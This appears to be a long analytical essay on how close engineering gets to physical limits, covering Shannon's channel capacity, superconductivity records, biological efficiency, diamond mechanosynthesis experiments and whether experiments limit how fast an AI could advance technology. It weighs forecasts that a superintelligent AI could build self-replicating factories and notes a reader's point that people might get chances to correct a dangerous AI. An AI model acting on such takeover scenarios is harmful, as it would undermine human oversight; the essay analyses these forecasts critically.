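Until 1948, communications engineers thought they had to use more power or repeat the message to reduce errors on a noisy line. If one digit in 100 arrives wrong, sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote reduces errors to about 3 in 10,000, but the message takes three times as long. Bringing the error rate close to zero this way would take so many repetitions that the line would carry almost no information per second.

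Claude Shannon proved that this sacrifice is unnecessary. Every channel has a capacity, C, which for a common type of noise is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A telephone line with 3,000 hertz of bandwidth and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 30,000 bits a second. A suitable code can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below the capacity if it uses long enough blocks of digits, but no code can do this at a higher rate.

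His proof showed that good codes exist but did not supply a usable one. He imagined assigning a random string of digits to each possible message and showed that such codes, on average, make very few errors, so at least one code must do that well. Almost any random code would work, whereas almost every guess fails in the secret-key example. But nobody could use such a code, because to read a block that carries 1,000 bits of data, a receiver would have to compare the signal with 2^1000, or about 10^301, possibilities.

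According to *Channel Coding*, a history of the subject, the field's central aim for the next half century was to find practical codes that approached the limit. For the first couple of decades, most researchers used algebra to build codes. Others developed codes closer to Shannon's random ones, beginning with Peter Elias's convolutional codes. By the early 1990s, the best codes in use still typically needed more than twice the power that Shannon's theorem requires.

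In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented "turbo codes" at an engineering conference. A turbo code protects the same data with two simple codes, one of which is applied to the digits in a shuffled order. Each of two decoders estimates how likely each digit is to be a 1, then passes its estimates to the other, which uses them to improve its own. After several rounds the decoders usually agree. IEEE's *Turbo Codes* reports that the method came within 0.5 decibels of the limit, using about 12 percent more power than the minimum, with one error in 100,000 bits. Many experts did not believe this at first, but by 1997 a considerable body of simulations supported it, according to *Interleaved concatenated codes* (Viterbi, Viterbi and Sindhushayana, 1997).

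The American engineer Robert Gallager invented an even better family of codes by the early 1960s. In his "low-density parity-check" codes, each check covers only a few digits, and the decoder passes estimates back and forth between digits and checks. If an estimate returns too soon through a short loop, the decoder treats it as new evidence. In MIT News, the engineer David Forney compares this to believing a rumour because the same few people keep repeating it. Gallager designed the codes to avoid short loops. They needed more computation than the machines of the time could handle, and most researchers forgot about them until the 1990s.

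*On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) describes an error-correcting code whose theoretical threshold is within 0.0045 decibels of the Shannon limit, or 0.1 percent in power. In simulation, a somewhat simpler code came within 0.04 decibels, or about 1 percent, using blocks of ten million digits. Half of those digits are data, so a telephone call carrying 10,000 bits a second would take more than eight minutes to fill one block. That delay makes the last fraction of a decibel useless for conversation. Researchers have since proved that for some codes the gap to capacity shrinks to zero as the blocks grow. For some of the codes listed in the *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026), however, the proof assumes a decoder that always finds the most probable message, which is generally impractical for long blocks. Engineers are still looking for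 better decoders, as in *Hidden Markov Model Decoding for LDPC Codes* (2025).

Shannon's case is the best support for the First Law, because he proved the limit before anyone had a practical method and engineers then came within about 1 percent of it. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because a designer can test a code on a computer, needs no new material, and benefits from every improvement in chips. Gallager's codes went unused for three decades, largely because computation was too expensive, so a cleverer engineer might have invented turbo codes in 1960 and been unable to sell them.

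### A gap that is still open

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a critical temperature. Nobody has one that works at room temperature (about 295 kelvin) and ordinary pressure, although the rewards would be large. The physicist Ching-Wu Chu says in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Smash Superconductivity Record at Normal Pressure* that the electricity grid loses about 8 percent of what it transmits.

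The highest temperature at which a material is known to superconduct at ordinary pressure has risen in jumps. In 1911, experimenters discovered that mercury superconducts at 4.2 kelvin. Other metals brought the record to 23 kelvin by 1974. A new family of copper oxides then raised it to 93 kelvin in 1987 and 133 in 1993, where it stayed for more than 30 years. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues raised it to 151 kelvin, or −122°C, in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (2026). They squeezed crystals about a tenth of a millimetre wide to between 100,000 and 300,000 atmospheres, cooled them to 4.2 kelvin and released the pressure suddenly, so that some of the effect of squeezing remained. That effect is fragile, and one sample's critical temperature fell from 147 to 143 kelvin after the sample warmed to room temperature.

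Experimenters have reported superconductivity at much higher temperatures under continuous pressure. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) report it at up to 298 kelvin in a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen. They saw it in thirteen runs, but other laboratories will want to repeat the work because *Nature* has retracted two earlier claims of this kind by another group. If the result is right, it shows that superconductivity is possible at room temperature, though the experiment used about two million atmospheres of pressure, more than half the pressure at the centre of the Earth.

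Theory has been a poor guide to the limits of superconductivity. In conventional superconductors, the best-understood kind, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. In the 1960s and 1970s physicists believed, partly from the metals they knew, that these materials could not superconduct above about 30 to 40 kelvin. Hydrogen compounds under pressure later superconducted at several times that temperature. At ordinary pressure the conventional record is 39 kelvin, in magnesium diboride, which is still within the old estimate.

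*Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature* (Trachenko, Monserrat and colleagues, 2024) starts from fundamental constants instead. Hydrogen, the lightest atom, vibrates fastest, and the strength of chemical bonds limits how fast. Expressed as a temperature, the highest frequency is roughly the characteristic energy of an electron in an atom (13.6 electronvolts) divided by the square root of the proton-to-electron mass ratio (1,836), or about 3,680 kelvin. Superconducting critical temperatures are at most 10 to 20 percent of that, which gives an upper bound between 370 and 740 kelvin, comfortably above room temperature.

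Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*, checked this reasoning against calculations for more than 20,000 metals. A standard formula gives the critical temperature as

T = (ω/1.20) × exp[−1.04(1 + λ)/(λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ))]

where ω is an average vibration frequency, λ is how strongly the vibrations affect the electrons, and μ measures how much the electrons repel each other. The fastest vibrations in a material often contribute little to pairing, so ω rarely exceeds 1,800 kelvin. With λ = 2 and μ = 0.1, that would still allow 260 kelvin. But materials with fast vibrations tend to have weak coupling. If λ is only 0.55, the same ω gives about 31 kelvin.

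The best compromises that Gao and colleagues found are two hypothetical compounds of lithium, hydrogen and either silver or gold, with critical temperatures of about 109 and 116 kelvin by their preferred method. Both are unstable and would tend to break down. Gao and colleagues conclude that physical law does not forbid conventional superconductivity above 100 to 120 kelvin at ordinary pressure, but that anyone is "extremely unlikely" to make such a material. Trachenko's bound rests on the same physics but is three to seven times higher than this estimate. The lower figure reflects the fact that a material's properties cannot be chosen independently.

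Even so, 20,000 metals are a small sample of what chemists might make, and the estimate does not cover the copper oxides, in which something other than atomic vibrations probably pairs the electrons. In *Heuristic bounds on superconductivity and how to exceed them*, Hofmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) constructed theoretical models that break several of the usual rules for the highest critical temperature. In *Fundamental limits on the electron-phonon coupling and superconducting Tc*, Semenok, Altshuler and Yuzbashyan (2024) concluded that room-temperature superconductivity is feasible, though only in hydrogen compounds. An AI that searched for such a material might find one, or might establish after a long search that none is stable, and current knowledge is not enough to predict either outcome with confidence.

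### Why evolution might fall short

Yudkowsky and Soares expect large gains over biology partly because evolution has to work in small steps that are each useful. Their example in *If Anyone Builds It* is the nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx. It runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and goes back up, a detour of about fifteen feet. The route was direct in fish but grew longer as necks did, and rerouting the nerve would take several simultaneous changes that are useless separately. If a design needs five genes that are each present in a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 has all five.

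Selection is also slow. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s takes roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. For an advantage of 3 percent and 100,000 animals, this gives the 768 generations that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. For a population of a million they give 2,763 generations, which fits an advantage of 1 percent, but at 3 percent the formula gives 921. For humans, 921 generations is about 23,000 years, but bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would take two weeks. This argument is therefore much stronger for giraffes than for the machinery inside cells, most of which evolved in microbes.

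Yudkowsky and Soares's other argument is about materials, and asks why flesh can't be as strong as steel. Proteins fold into shape under forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. This helps evolution, because a small mutation often changes a protein slightly instead of ruining it, but it makes for weak structures. Spider dragline silk, which is a protein, still comes close to steel. It breaks at around 1.2 GPa, compared with 2 GPa for good steel wire, and is a sixth as dense. Protein can therefore be stronger than steel for its weight, though it is still far weaker than flawless carbon.

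The AI researcher Jacob Cannell takes nearly the opposite view. A forum question, *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, attributes to him the claim that organisms come within a factor of ten of the best possible performance. He argues that evolution reliably finds "Pareto-optimal" designs, which can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. His examples are cells that work near Landauer's limit, eyes that detect single photons, and brains. He also disputes a common example of bad design, the human retina. Its nerves lie in front of its light-detecting cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the octopus's arrangement, with the nerves behind. Cannell says the human arrangement may be better overall, though the trade-offs are complex.

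### Measurements on cells, eyes and leaves

Cannell is clearly right about some molecular machines. ATP synthase is a rotary motor that makes ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. In 1998 researchers in Japan ran part of it backwards, feeding it ATP and watching it turn a filament through water. It produced a torque of about 40 piconewton-nanometres, and each ATP molecule turned it by a third of a revolution, or 2.09 radians. Each molecule therefore supplied about 84 piconewton-nanometres of work, nearly all the energy it releases. A designer might make a smaller or faster motor but could hardly make a more efficient one. Even Yudkowsky and Soares call these molecular wheels extremely efficient.

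Landauer's limit on computation is relevant to ribosomes because they process information, selecting one of 20 amino acids at each step. Each selection is 4.3 bits, which takes at least about 3 kT of energy. The cell uses about four ATP molecules, or 80 kT, which is some 27 times the minimum. This is more than the factor of ten Cannell claimed but far closer to the limit than any chip, and some of the extra energy improves accuracy.

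Nerve cells do much worse. From measurements on blowflies, Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that sending one bit across a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, takes about 10,000 ATP molecules. That is nearly 300,000 times Landauer's minimum, a ratio no better than that of a logic step on a modern chip. Cannell could fairly reply that a signal has to travel some distance and arrive reliably, so the relevant minimum is much higher. Brains may then still be near a good trade-off, but that claim becomes harder to test because someone has to decide which requirements to count.

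A system can be much further from a physical limit than its parts are, and the eye is an example. A single photon is enough to trigger a rod cell in the retina, but in a 1942 experiment, people needed roughly 50 to 150 photons at the surface of the eye to see a flash reliably. The rods absorbed only about a tenth of those photons.

Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, vary even more. An enzyme cannot work faster than its raw material reaches it through the surrounding water. Carbonic anhydrase, which helps blood carry carbon dioxide, comes close to this limit and can process about a million molecules a second. But in a 2011 survey of several thousand enzymes, Arren Bar-Even and colleagues found that a typical one manages about ten reactions a second and falls short of the limit by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Many of these enzymes may already be as fast as they need to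 be. Plants do need a faster version of rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide for them, but it handles only a few molecules a second and often captures oxygen instead. Versions that make this error less often tend to be slower, as Cannell's view would predict.

Photosynthesis is the most relevant case for the solar-powered factory. Nearly every photon that a leaf's pigments absorb can set an electron moving, but later steps lose most of the energy. Researchers have calculated that plants could store at most 4.6 percent of the energy in sunlight, or 6 percent with the chemistry that maize uses. Over a season, the best crops of the two types have averaged 2.4 and 3.7 percent respectively, and most fields do worse. Commercial solar panels turn more than 20 percent of the energy into electricity, but they cannot grow, repair themselves or make sugar.

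Genetic engineers have already improved on what evolution produced in plants, at least for use on a farm. In 2019 American researchers reported that tobacco plants with a shorter pathway for dealing with Rubisco's errors grew about 40 percent more mass in the field. That gain is modest, well within Cannell's factor of ten.

The two sides are mostly right about different things. Microbes have evolved for billions of years in enormous populations, which has left little room for improvement in some of the small parts that every cell needs. Organisms fall much further short of physical limits where a better design would need different materials or a new layout. An AI would probably gain little by trying to make ATP synthase more efficient, but it could use solar panels to collect more sunlight than plants do.

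### Which limits make good forecasts

The First Law has worked best for limits calculated for one kind of device, using physics that covers nearly everything affecting its performance. Human engineers got at least three quarters of the way to the Shockley–Queisser limit in about 30 years. Reaching the same fraction of Betz's limit took around 70 years, partly because few people worked on wind power before oil prices rose in the 1970s, and reaching it for Carnot's limit took nearly 190. Codes came within 12 percent of Shannon's minimum power after 45 years. These intervals vary too much to predict when a new technology will get close to its limit, and many fast AIs working on the problem might shorten them.

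Bond energies and fundamental constants have been much worse guides to what people can achieve. Limits calculated from them describe an ideal material and leave out cracks, unstable compounds and properties that conflict with each other. A century after Griffith's work on fracture, the best carbon fibre has about 6 percent of the strength of a perfect sheet of carbon. Nobody knows whether any material can superconduct at room temperature and ordinary pressure.

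Both kinds of limit apply to the solar-powered factory. It is reasonable to expect a mature version to capture a large share of the energy that physics allows a solar cell to capture, because engineers have already done that with several materials. It is much less certain that the factory would have flawless diamond parts, since that depends on whether anyone can make them.

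## The attempt to build diamond atom by atom

Researchers have studied for more than twenty years whether it is possible to build diamond parts atom by atom. The method, called mechanosynthesis, makes chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting atoms or molecules instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid or gas. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle designed a tool that would add carbon to a diamond surface two atoms at a time, and calculated how it would behave. A laboratory in England later set out to test the idea, and a company in Canada has recently made a related tool work on silicon.

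### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of mechanosynthesis was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped molecules of carbon. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article on a site that promotes cryonics, summarises his two objections. Smalley thought a machine would have to control many atoms at once to steer a reaction, and that its "fat fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would not all fit. He also thought the fingers would be "sticky", because an atom that bonded to one might not come off in the right place.

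In an exchange of letters published in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. A tool would carry a small reactive group on an ordinary chemical bond, and the tool's shape and motion would determine which reaction happened. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without such fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals.

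Drexler's reply answers the "fat fingers" objection better than the "sticky fingers" objection. A tool that holds its load by a chemical bond has to break that bond to release the load, and whether the bond breaks depends on the tool and the surface. Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed about the exchange suggested that it had settled whether the technology was feasible.

Official reviews didn't settle the question either. Britain's Royal Society reported that it had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed journals. But it addressed the subject on only two pages, and cited little more than the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. In 2006, an American committee reviewed Drexler's analysis at the request of Congress and devoted four pages to the question. It identified no specific error in his calculations, though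 it did not trust them to predict how well real factories would perform. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee found the work hard to evaluate because it fitted neither conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, nor conventional engineering, which designs things people can build soon.

### A tool that has to let go

Freitas and Merkle had already calculated how one tool for placing dimers, pairs of bonded carbon atoms, would behave. They first described the tool in 2002, and in *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* they examined whether it would be stable and how tightly it would hold a dimer. The tip consists of small cages of carbon atoms arranged as in diamond, with silicon or germanium in place of the two carbon atoms that hold the dimer. These elements bond to carbon less strongly than carbon does, which should make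 the dimer easier to release.

A second study added a diamond surface. Freitas's patent, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, reprints it as an example. The researchers used density functional theory, a standard approximate method for calculating the energy of electrons in molecules and solids, to find the energy at each stage as the tool came down, touched the surface and withdrew.

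The first half of the operation, in which the dimer bonds to the surface while still attached to the tool, looked easy because bonding lowers the energy by about 3 electronvolts (eV). That is roughly 120 times the typical energy of random heat motion at room temperature.

Withdrawing the tool and leaving the dimer behind takes about 5 eV, which a microscope can supply by pulling. Supplying 5 eV over 0.2 nanometres requires an average force of 4 billionths of a newton, well within the range of such instruments. A factory that recovered none of this energy would lose about 20 million joules per kilogram of diamond, less than the minimum needed to make diamond from carbon dioxide.

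Pulling the tool away may break the wrong bonds, because lifting the dimer back off the surface takes less energy than leaving it there. This is Smalley's sticky finger problem. When the researchers simulated the motion of the atoms, the germanium tool left the dimer behind in one attempt out of five, and the silicon tool never did. They thought the germanium tool's rate was good enough for a demonstration, though not for manufacturing. One success in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4 to 62 percent.

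A later paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), gave a much better result. It simulated silicon, germanium and tin versions of the tool step by step. Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface* reports that the work took over 100,000 hours of processor time, and that the germanium tool placed the dimer at both room temperature and 80 kelvin.

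A tool can reliably produce the higher-energy outcome because, when it pulls a structure apart, the first bond to break can decide the result. Which bond breaks first depends on the angle of the pull and on how the atoms happen to be moving, so the energies of the starting and finishing states are not enough to predict what the tool will do. If the bonds could break and re-form many times before the tool left, the lower-energy outcome would be favored, because at room temperature an advantage of 1 eV makes an outcome about 10^17 times more likely.

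In 2005, Drexler and the chemist Damian Allis tried to avoid the problem with a different tool. *Design and Analysis of a Molecular Tool for Carbon Transfer in Mechanosynthesis* describes a stiff cage that holds the dimer with strained bonds. The strain weakens these bonds enough that moving the dimer to a diamond-like structure, which binds carbon by about 7 eV per atom, should release energy.

Building diamond also takes more than placing dimers. Calculations showed that two copies of the original tool would fuse if their dimers met, and that a dimer could pull hydrogen atoms off a neighbouring tool. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008) proposed nine tools for building with diamond, including one for removing hydrogen and another for putting it back.

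### Ten months at Nottingham

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, moves molecules with scanning probes, microscopes that sense a surface with a very sharp tip. In 2004 he wrote a detailed critique of the plans to build diamond. He called even the basic dimer reaction "practically near-impossible" and asked how an experimenter would locate one tool with another. He explained that it took a lot of time and patience to get a tip that could both image atoms and handle molecules reliably, and that he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip.

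Moriarty nevertheless approved of the attempt. The Kurzweil Library's *How To Make a Nanodiamond* records that he posted objections to one of Freitas's two proposed ways of making the tool, and that the two men worked through them by letter as friendly collaborators. Moriarty then joined the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers around Freitas and Merkle who hoped to build a molecular factory, where his was the only experimental team.

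The project began in 2008. After ten months on diamond, the team had only a few poorly resolved images of the surface, so it moved to silicon.

Moriarty later explained why diamond had been so difficult. An experimenter who damages the tip while working on silicon can usually repair it with a voltage pulse or by pressing it into the surface, which coats it with fresh silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Diamond surfaces also take much more work to prepare than silicon, which routinely becomes flat and clean when heated to about 1,200°C with an electric current. In 2010, another laboratory published the first force-sensing microscope images of diamond that showed individual atoms.

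Without such images, nobody could have told whether a dimer had landed in the right place. The team therefore never reached the step that Freitas and Merkle had calculated, so its work provides no evidence about whether the germanium tool would have released the dimer.

The team did much better on silicon, where it learned to flip pairs of surface atoms from one tilt to the other by mechanical force alone. This showed that a tip can control the position of bonded atoms, but the team did not add any atoms to the surface.

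### Forecasts of molecular manufacturing

The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to demonstrate diamond mechanosynthesis, then assemble complex structures under computer control, then run many tools in parallel. It expected to finish this by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. It did not have the funding it wanted, and by 2023 nobody had placed even one dimer on diamond.

Earlier forecasts had been more optimistic. In 1995 Drexler suggested 2015 as a rough date for molecular manufacturing, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive no later than 2010. Both dates passed without it. According to Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* (2023), Kurzweil predicted in 2000 that people would be able to flood their brains with tiny robots by around 2030.

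Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a form of the technology powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to develop it. Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort at the time, so a decade without the technology would not clearly refute their forecast. Moriarty, Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone all expected it to take longer. In 2022 Drexler said that people were still "building tools that will enable us to build tools" that would in turn make further tools.

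### Carbon on silicon, 2025–2026

Freitas and Merkle's work has continued at Nanofactory Corporation, now CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. Allis joined the company in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post on his blog, Somewhereville. Since 2025, the company has published the most advanced experiments in the field.

The company's main invention addresses a problem with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. The microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a sample and measures the tiny current between them. Experimenters often don't know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change without warning. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles of tip and sample.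 They made the moving probe out of silicon with a broad, flat end, and scattered tall molecules over the sample. When the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip, and the microscope produces an image of the probe.

The same molecule can also react with the probe, so it serves as a tool whose structure chemists know because they made it. After using it, the experimenters move to another molecule and inspect the result. They can restore the probe by heating it to 1,200°C, which they did at least a dozen times. This uses the same property that had made silicon easier than diamond at Nottingham.

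Each tool is a diamond-like cage with one germanium atom, standing on three legs. Two carbon atoms sit on top, capped by an iodine atom. The experimenters remove the cap with a voltage, line the tool up with a chosen spot and set the voltage to zero. Then they bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step, until something changes. In their first test, they pulled a chosen hydrogen atom off the silicon in 27 of 28 trials.

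Cowie, Deimert and colleagues went on to add carbon in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). They started with silicon covered in hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to make a place where a dimer could bond. The table shows how often each step succeeded as they built two chains of four carbon atoms side by side.

| Step | Successes | Success rate |
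|---|---|---|
| Place the first dimer | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second dimer beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one dimer to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other dimer to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the sequence without a mistake. In another demonstration, Cowie and colleagues arranged nine dimers in an X. The structures lasted for days or weeks at 4 kelvin.

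The tool behaved differently on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that it left its dimer behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54 percent). In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. They then made a version with shorter legs and carbon in place of the germanium. This version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts and never released its dimer.

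Calculated bond energies predicted some of these results better than others. The dimer's bond to the carbon version of the tool is about 0.3 eV stronger than its bond to silicon, so Blue and colleagues expected that tool to keep its dimer, and it did. With germanium, the two bonds differ by less than 0.1 eV, slightly favouring the tool keeping its dimer, but the tool released it 93 percent of the time on the hydrogen-covered surface. The bond energies alone would have given the wrong prediction, although a fuller simulation of the tool and the surface agreed with the outcome.

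### What the new results settle

Allis writes that the company has resolved a feasibility debate of more than three decades. Biostasis makes the narrower claim that fat and sticky fingers proved to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions" in these systems, which seems right. The germanium tool put carbon where the experimenters wanted it and usually let go, without a separate finger for every nearby atom, so such reactions are possible in principle.

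Smalley's objections still describe real difficulties. The carbon version of the tool is a clear example of a sticky finger. Crowding may also have caused some of the failures in the last step of the sequence, where the new dimer had to go next to a finished chain. Cowie and colleagues suspect that the tool sometimes bonded to that chain instead of its target, or that the growing chain bonded to its neighbour. But with only 32 attempts, the lower success rate could be partly chance.

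All these results come from one company, which owns patents on the work and has not made its data public. The papers are preprints, which may not have completed peer review. The researchers identify what they have built mainly by comparing images with simulations. Another of the company's papers, from July 2026, strengthens the identification by reporting the same two-carbon structures, made by a different method: firing electrons at acetylene and ethylene on silicon.

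Even if every result holds up, the company has not made diamond. Its longest carbon chain has four atoms. It worked on silicon in a vacuum, building the carbon chains at 4 kelvin and removing silicon at no more than 77 kelvin. Each tool places one dimer, and nobody has shown how to reload it. At a success rate of 93 percent, only about one in a thousand runs of 100 placements would have no mistakes. A respirocyte would need billions of placements, so its builder would have to find and repair errors as they occurred. Blue and colleagues took a first step towards this when they noticed a stray silicon atom and removed it.

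### How much the episode counts against the theory

The Nottingham project failed because of a practical obstacle that the theory left out. Freitas and Merkle's calculations started with a perfect tool above a clean surface, and the experimenters never got that far. Someone with laboratory experience could foresee the problem, as Moriarty had warned about tips four years before his own project began. A forecaster who checks only whether the central reaction works can therefore be much too optimistic, even if that check is correct.

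But ten months of work by one team was far too little to show that the tool could not work. Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. He thought progress had been slow mainly because the science was difficult, whereas Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to develop it.

The Canadian results give some support to both. The paper that introduced the inverted microscope has sixty authors, so a larger and longer effort achieved what Nottingham could not. Allis notes in Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) that the tool follows a design approach from many years earlier, so the theoretical work was useful. Yet getting from the first dimer tool to dimers on silicon, a much easier surface than diamond, took more than twenty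 years. In 2023, Moriarty could still say that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with scanning probes. Three years later, Cowie and colleagues were adding carbon to carbon already in place, so his description needs updating. Molecular factories remain a long way off.

Some writers think that whether diamond can be built atom by atom matters little to forecasts about AI. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that an AI that couldn't build Drexler's machines could instead design organisms whose DNA carried plans for large machines, such as a nuclear power plant or a chip factory. If that failed too, it could use ordinary robot factories that copy themselves. Yudkowsky has retreated less, from calling the machines an AI might build "diamondoid bacteria" to mostly preferring "covalently bonded". He said the older term made people worry that nobody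 knew how to assemble diamond. The new description is much harder to test, since covalent bonds also hold together the molecules of every living bacterium.

Switching to another technology can save the conclusion that an AI could eventually replace human industry, but not a forecast that depends on tiny machines multiplying quickly and in secret. One reader of *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* guesses that a machine shop would need about five years, rather than the five weeks the post cites, to copy everything in it that a machine shop can make. Another points out that people would notice robot mines and factories, and might get two or three chances to correct a dangerous AI that had to rely on such facilities.

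## How far reasoning can replace experiment

A better reasoner might have foreseen the trouble that the Nottingham team had with its microscope tips on diamond, but it could not have deduced which atoms were at the end of a particular tip at a given time. When nobody knows how to build a machine, some of the missing facts can be deduced from existing records, but others have to be measured. How soon an AI could build the machine depends largely on how many measurements it needs and how long they take.

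### The arithmetic of waiting

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a shopping trip to explain the problem. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A vehicle ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast as before. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so no vehicle can make the trip more than three times as fast.

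Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction w of a project is waiting that nobody can hurry, and the rest goes k times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If waiting for experiments takes up a fraction w of a project's original time, and an AI does the rest of the work k times faster, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/w, however large k becomes. To do a century's work in a year, the AI would have to reduce the waiting to less than one percent of the original time.

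The rule treats the waiting time as fixed, but an experimenter can often shorten it by running tests in parallel. Suppose the right setting for an instrument is one of a million, and each test takes a week and shows only whether the chosen setting was too high or too low. Someone running one test at a time can halve the range each week, so finding the right setting takes 20 weeks. Someone with 999 instruments can narrow the range to 1,000 settings in the first week and find the right one in the second, using about 2,000 tests instead of 20.

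This only helps an experimenter who already knows which setting matters. If the first test reveals an unexpected effect, the next test may need equipment that nobody would have thought to build before. A project with 50 such surprises, a month apart, takes about four years no matter how fast its designer thinks.

### Ways to need fewer tests

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for experiments, but they expect the delay to be much shorter than people assume. An AI might realise that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many unreliable tests at once, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards, since the extra thinking would take it little time. It could also build faster equipment. For example, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many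 drugs, instead of ordering the drugs one by one from a laboratory. It could also take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true.

Engineers can sometimes prepare for either answer to a question before they know which is right. A GPS test satellite launched in 1977 carried a clock correction for Einstein's theory of relativity that engineers could switch on from the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the arrangement slightly differently, saying that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one of which allowed for relativity. The engineers left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by an amount within one percent of the prediction, and switched it on. They could do this because there were only two possibilities and they knew what each would look like. Someone building the solar-powered factory would face many more unknowns, and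 might not be able to list the possible answers.

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that people can remove a bottleneck partway through a project. But the researchers already knew how to read DNA when they started, and the work still took 13 years.

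General relativity is a better example of getting an answer from old data. Astronomers first tested it on new data in 1919, by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, careful thinkers did not need the photographs, because the theory already explained the orbit of Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Urbain Le Verrier reported this discrepancy in 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915.

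Le Verrier's career shows why existing data may not be enough. He had earlier explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of the position he gave. He then explained Mercury's orbit the same way. Astronomers spent decades looking for this second planet, which they named Vulcan, but it does not exist. He had reasoned from the same sort of evidence both times, and astronomers needed telescopes to find out which conclusion was right. A superintelligence in 1859 might also have thought of Einstein's explanation, but it would still have had to choose between that and a small planet close to the Sun.

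### Kelly on "thinkism" and Amodei on limiting factors

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading and contemplating the whole scientific literature. The necessary facts are missing, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. An earlier essay of his, which *Think Twice* (2013) quotes at length, adds that simulations don't avoid the delay, because somebody has to check a simulated cell against a real one, which still runs at its natural speed.

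Kelly's argument is strongest for ageing, his main example. The direct way to find out whether a treatment lets people live to 120 is to wait, though a researcher might find an early sign that predicts the result. The argument is weaker for machines that work quickly. If someone had a prototype factory that copied itself every hour, they could test several generations in an afternoon.

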